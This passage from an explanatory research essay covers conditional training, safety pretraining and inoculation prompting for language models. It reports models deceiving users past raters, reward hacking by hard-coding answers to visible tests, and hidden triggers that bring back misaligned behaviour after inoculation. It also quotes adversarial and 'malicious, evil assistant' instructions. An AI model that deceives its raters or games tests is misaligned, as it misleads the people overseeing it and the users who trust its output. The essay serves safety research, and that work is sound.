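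| Second-highest rating requested | 14 | 0.5 | 86 |
| Top rating and a separate check for deception | 97 | 3 | 0 |

RLHF at this setting does much worse than conditioning, because it keeps favouring whatever is most likely to get a top rating. This supports the argument for conditioning, but a conditioned model that deceives its users in 23% of its answers is still unacceptable. In the ideal case, filtered fine-tuning on top-rated responses would give the same rate.

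The fifth row assumes that 30% of excellent responses, 5% of deceptive ones and 10% of the rest get the second-highest rating. Requesting that rating removes nearly all the deception, but also most of the quality. This works only because most deceptive responses get the highest rating, which a developer wouldn't normally know.

Adding a second rater with the same weakness makes things worse, because deceptive responses are more likely than excellent ones to pass both raters. The last row adds a different kind of check that passes 90% of excellent responses and 10% of deceptive ones. Improving the labels in this way helps far more than changing which existing label to request.

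### Labels throughout pretraining

The experiments so far introduced labels only after a model had learned to imitate ordinary text. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* tested whether labels work better when they are used from the start of training. The researchers trained models with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on 3.3 billion tokens. They trained each model for one of three goals: avoiding toxic text, avoiding revealing personal information such as email addresses, or writing Python that follows the standard style guide, PEP 8.

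Automatic tools scored every sentence or line of code. Conditional training put a token marking good or bad before each one, except for a random 1% left unlabelled. During generation, the researchers started with the good token and blocked the bad one, because the model could otherwise have produced it partway through a text. They compared conditional training with ordinary pretraining, filtering, unlikelihood training and two forms of weighted regression.

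Conditional training reduced the average toxicity score by 92%, from 0.0141 to 0.0011. It had the lowest rate of undesired output on toxicity and personal information, while filtering did slightly better on code style. But filtering made the models for personal information and code considerably less capable, measured by how far their predictions differed from those of much larger models. Both forms of weighted regression helped only a little. Unlikelihood training worked well on toxicity but poorly on the other two tasks.

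The conditional models kept most of their general ability. They slightly outperformed ordinary models at predicting the last word of a passage and came close to them on language-understanding tests after further training. Their text was a little less varied. But conditional training made the models worse at writing working code, and filtering did better than conditional training at this.

The researchers also had a version of InstructGPT write prompts designed to provoke bad output, over ten rounds, each building on the most successful prompts so far. Averaged over these prompts, conditional models produced up to ten times less toxic text and personal information than ordinary ones. Unlikelihood training was the most robust method on toxicity but the least robust on personal information. Every model's output kept getting worse as the rounds continued, with no sign of levelling off.

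The results are less favourable for the single worst prompts. The table shows the average score of the responses to the most damaging prompt found for each model. Lower scores are better, and the scales differ between tasks.

| | Toxicity | Personal information | Code style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | 0.96 | 0.036 | 0.41 |
| Conditional training | 0.16 | 0.058 | 0.71 |

On two of the three tasks, a determined attacker could get worse output from the conditional model than from the ordinary one. These results are noisy because they are extreme values from a search, but they show that a model whose output is good on average can still produce bad output under attack.

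### Pretraining compared with later fine-tuning

The same researchers also took ordinary models after 50% or 90% of their training and used the feedback methods only for the remainder. Using labels from the start gave better results on all three tasks. For personal information, where a lower score is better, the final score was 0.0013 with labels throughout, 0.0018 with labels for the last half and 0.0023 with labels for the last tenth. It also took ten rounds of adversarial prompts to raise the fully labelled model's score to the level that a fine-tuned model reached after one.

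This is good evidence that more labelled training helps, but it doesn't show that labelled pretraining beats RLHF. The researchers tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty but left it out because it didn't give them competitive results. The late start also put conditional fine-tuning at a disadvantage, since introducing the new tokens made the models noticeably worse for the first 100 million tokens of fine-tuning, a third of the shorter run. The researchers also used the same tools to label the data and measure the results.

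Google then used control tokens on a fraction of the pretraining data for its PaLM 2 model, with good results on toxicity according to the same paper. In the most direct successor, *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters and inserted a tag into potentially harmful passages of its training data. When the model is used, a search procedure called SafeBeam chooses continuations after which the model is unlikely to produce the tag. The developer therefore uses the model's prediction of the bad label as a warning, rather than requesting a good outcome.

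The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 38.8% to 8.4%, but the tags were only one part of the method. Maini and colleagues also filtered the data, rewrote harmful web pages as 100 billion tokens of explanatory text, and added examples of refusals and moral education. The model sometimes refused harmless requests. The researchers report that tags introduced only during fine-tuning lose their effect after further training on harmless data, which is another reason to introduce them earlier.

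More recent work has moved away from labels. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) describes the 2023 control tokens as an early success, but it uses DPO on newly generated text during continued pretraining, which reintroduces the negative gradient.

### The bad behaviour is still there

Conditional training doesn't remove bad behaviour, and it can make the model produce it more reliably when given the bad label. In the earlier mathematics experiment, requesting bad feedback produced far more wrong solutions after training than before.

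The model can still produce the bad outcome when given the bad label, which matters most if users can choose the label. A company that runs the model on its own servers can add the good token itself, delete any label tokens from what users type, and block the bad token in the output. It can't do this reliably with labels written in ordinary words, because a user can paraphrase them. If the company publishes the weights, anyone can request the bad outcome. Deleting the bad token's vector makes this harder but not impossible, because the rest of the network still holds what the model learned.

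Training on labelled examples of rude or badly written text may be an acceptable risk, since most models can produce such text anyway. Instructions that could help someone build a weapon are safer left out of the training data, because a label gives no protection against a person who controls the model.

There are also reasons to keep undesirable text in the training data. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* argues that filtering it out wastes scarce data, makes models less robust and can strengthen social biases, so a model should train on it while learning not to imitate it. Maini and colleagues likewise want a model to learn about the Holocaust and understand its consequences. They rewrite such material to include that context, whereas a label keeps the original words and adds only a judgement.

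A model that knows bad text as bad can also help to detect it. With ideal training,

$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x, \text{bad})}{\pi(y \mid x, \text{good})} = \frac{p(\text{bad} \mid x, y)}{p(\text{good} \mid x, y)} \cdot \frac{p(\text{good} \mid x)}{p(\text{bad} \mid x)}$$

so comparing a response's probabilities under the two labels shows how likely it is to be bad. For response A in the earlier example, the probabilities are 0.74 and 0.22. After correcting for how common the two labels are, the odds of a bad rating come out at 4 to 1, which matches its 80% chance of one. A model trained only on filtered data has no bad label with which to make this comparison. The detector inherits the raters' mistakes, however, so it would miss most of the deceptive responses in the example above.

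### Requesting bad behaviour during training

Inoculation prompting, which two groups introduced in October 2025, extends the idea of a bad label. The developer adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the bad behaviour found in the training responses, then leaves the instruction out when the model is used. This requires no ratings or good examples, but the developer has to know what is wrong with the data.

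In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan, Woodruff and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers written in capital letters, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" in every training prompt. The model later answered mostly in English, often in capitals. It had learned to use capitals largely without learning to answer in Spanish, although the two always occurred together in the training answers.

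The logit formula given earlier may explain why. Training on token $j$ raises its logit in proportion to $1 - \pi_j$. If the first token of a Spanish answer has a probability of 1%, this factor is 0.99. If an instruction has already raised the probability to 90%, the factor is only 0.10, so there is less pressure on the model to change in ways that carry over to other prompts. Tan and colleagues propose the same explanation, that the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising. In support of this, an instruction worked only if it described the behaviour. After they taught a model that somebody called Bob speaks Spanish, "You are Bob" worked about as well as asking for Spanish directly. The effect was weaker in a similar test with a persona called Alice, who writes in capitals.

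They then applied the method to emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced the wider misbehaviour on three datasets, though the models still learned the narrow behaviour.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can learn a useful skill from flawed examples. They trained one model only on programs that passed the visible test by hard-coding its answer, and included an instruction asking for such programs in the training prompts. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model later wrote more correct solutions than before training. They think it learned to follow instructions and write valid code from these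 examples. This is some of the clearest evidence in this field that bad responses can teach something useful under a different prompt.

They also reduced toxic replies, agreement with users' wrong answers in mathematics, and reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. Instructions that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training generally worked better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four tests. In a fifth test, the starting model did not follow the instructions, so this way of choosing them failed.

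The method is sensitive to wording. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced agreement with wrong answers, while "Respond as if the above solution is correct" was much less effective. Preliminary results suggest that longer training weakens the protection. Two of the six models also became more willing to follow instructions that asked for bad behaviour, which is another form of the problem that users can set the label. When the data did not contain the bad behaviour, the instructions did not significantly reduce performance on the main tasks, though one model became worse at following other instructions.

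### How suppressed behaviour returns

Inoculation can hide a behaviour from ordinary tests without removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that inoculated models behaved well on standard questions but badly when a system prompt resembled the training instruction. Harmless prompts of a similar form could also trigger the behaviour, as could prompts with the opposite meaning. The problem was smaller, but still present, when the training responses came from the model itself or included its reasoning. This matters in practice because Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in the reinforcement learning of its production models, as Dubiński and colleagues note.

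The same study shows that bad data can turn a feature of the prompt into a label that no developer chose. GPT-4o was trained on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to standard questions were misaligned. But a model trained on 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time when asked to answer in the form of a Python string. In another test, 20% of the training data was recipes for poisonous fish dishes. The model gave no bad answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were bad when the trip was a fishing trip.

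Conditional training may share this weakness. An explicit bad label gives the model a simpler way to predict which text will be bad, so it might rely less on accidental cues. But if most of the bad examples come from one website or concern one subject, the website or subject also predicts bad text, and a good label may not fully override it. A developer can check for this by requesting the good outcome on prompts that closely resemble the bad examples.

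*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts bring back more of the suppressed behaviour when the internal state they produce in the model is closer to the one produced by the training instruction. This fits the earlier formula, in which leakage between labels depends on the inner product of two such states. It would also explain why prompting with the opposite of the training instruction is dangerous, since "You write secure code" and "You write insecure code" are about the same subject and share almost all their words.

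*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tries to make the trigger narrower. It adds the instruction only to examples that contain the unwanted behaviour. The clean examples get neutral prompts, unrelated statements, requests for the opposite behaviour, or a direct order to reject the instruction, in roughly equal numbers. The model therefore sees good responses after the kinds of prompt that might otherwise become triggers. This brings inoculation closer to ordinary conditional training, because the developer again has to know which examples are good and which bad.

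*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) replaces the instruction with added parameters, partly because instructions often fail to produce the behaviour they describe. The best of ten rewordings told the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor". The instructions may fail because the starting model refuses harmful requests. If so, a model trained well to refuse may be harder to inoculate with words, because it does not follow the instruction meant to account for the bad examples.
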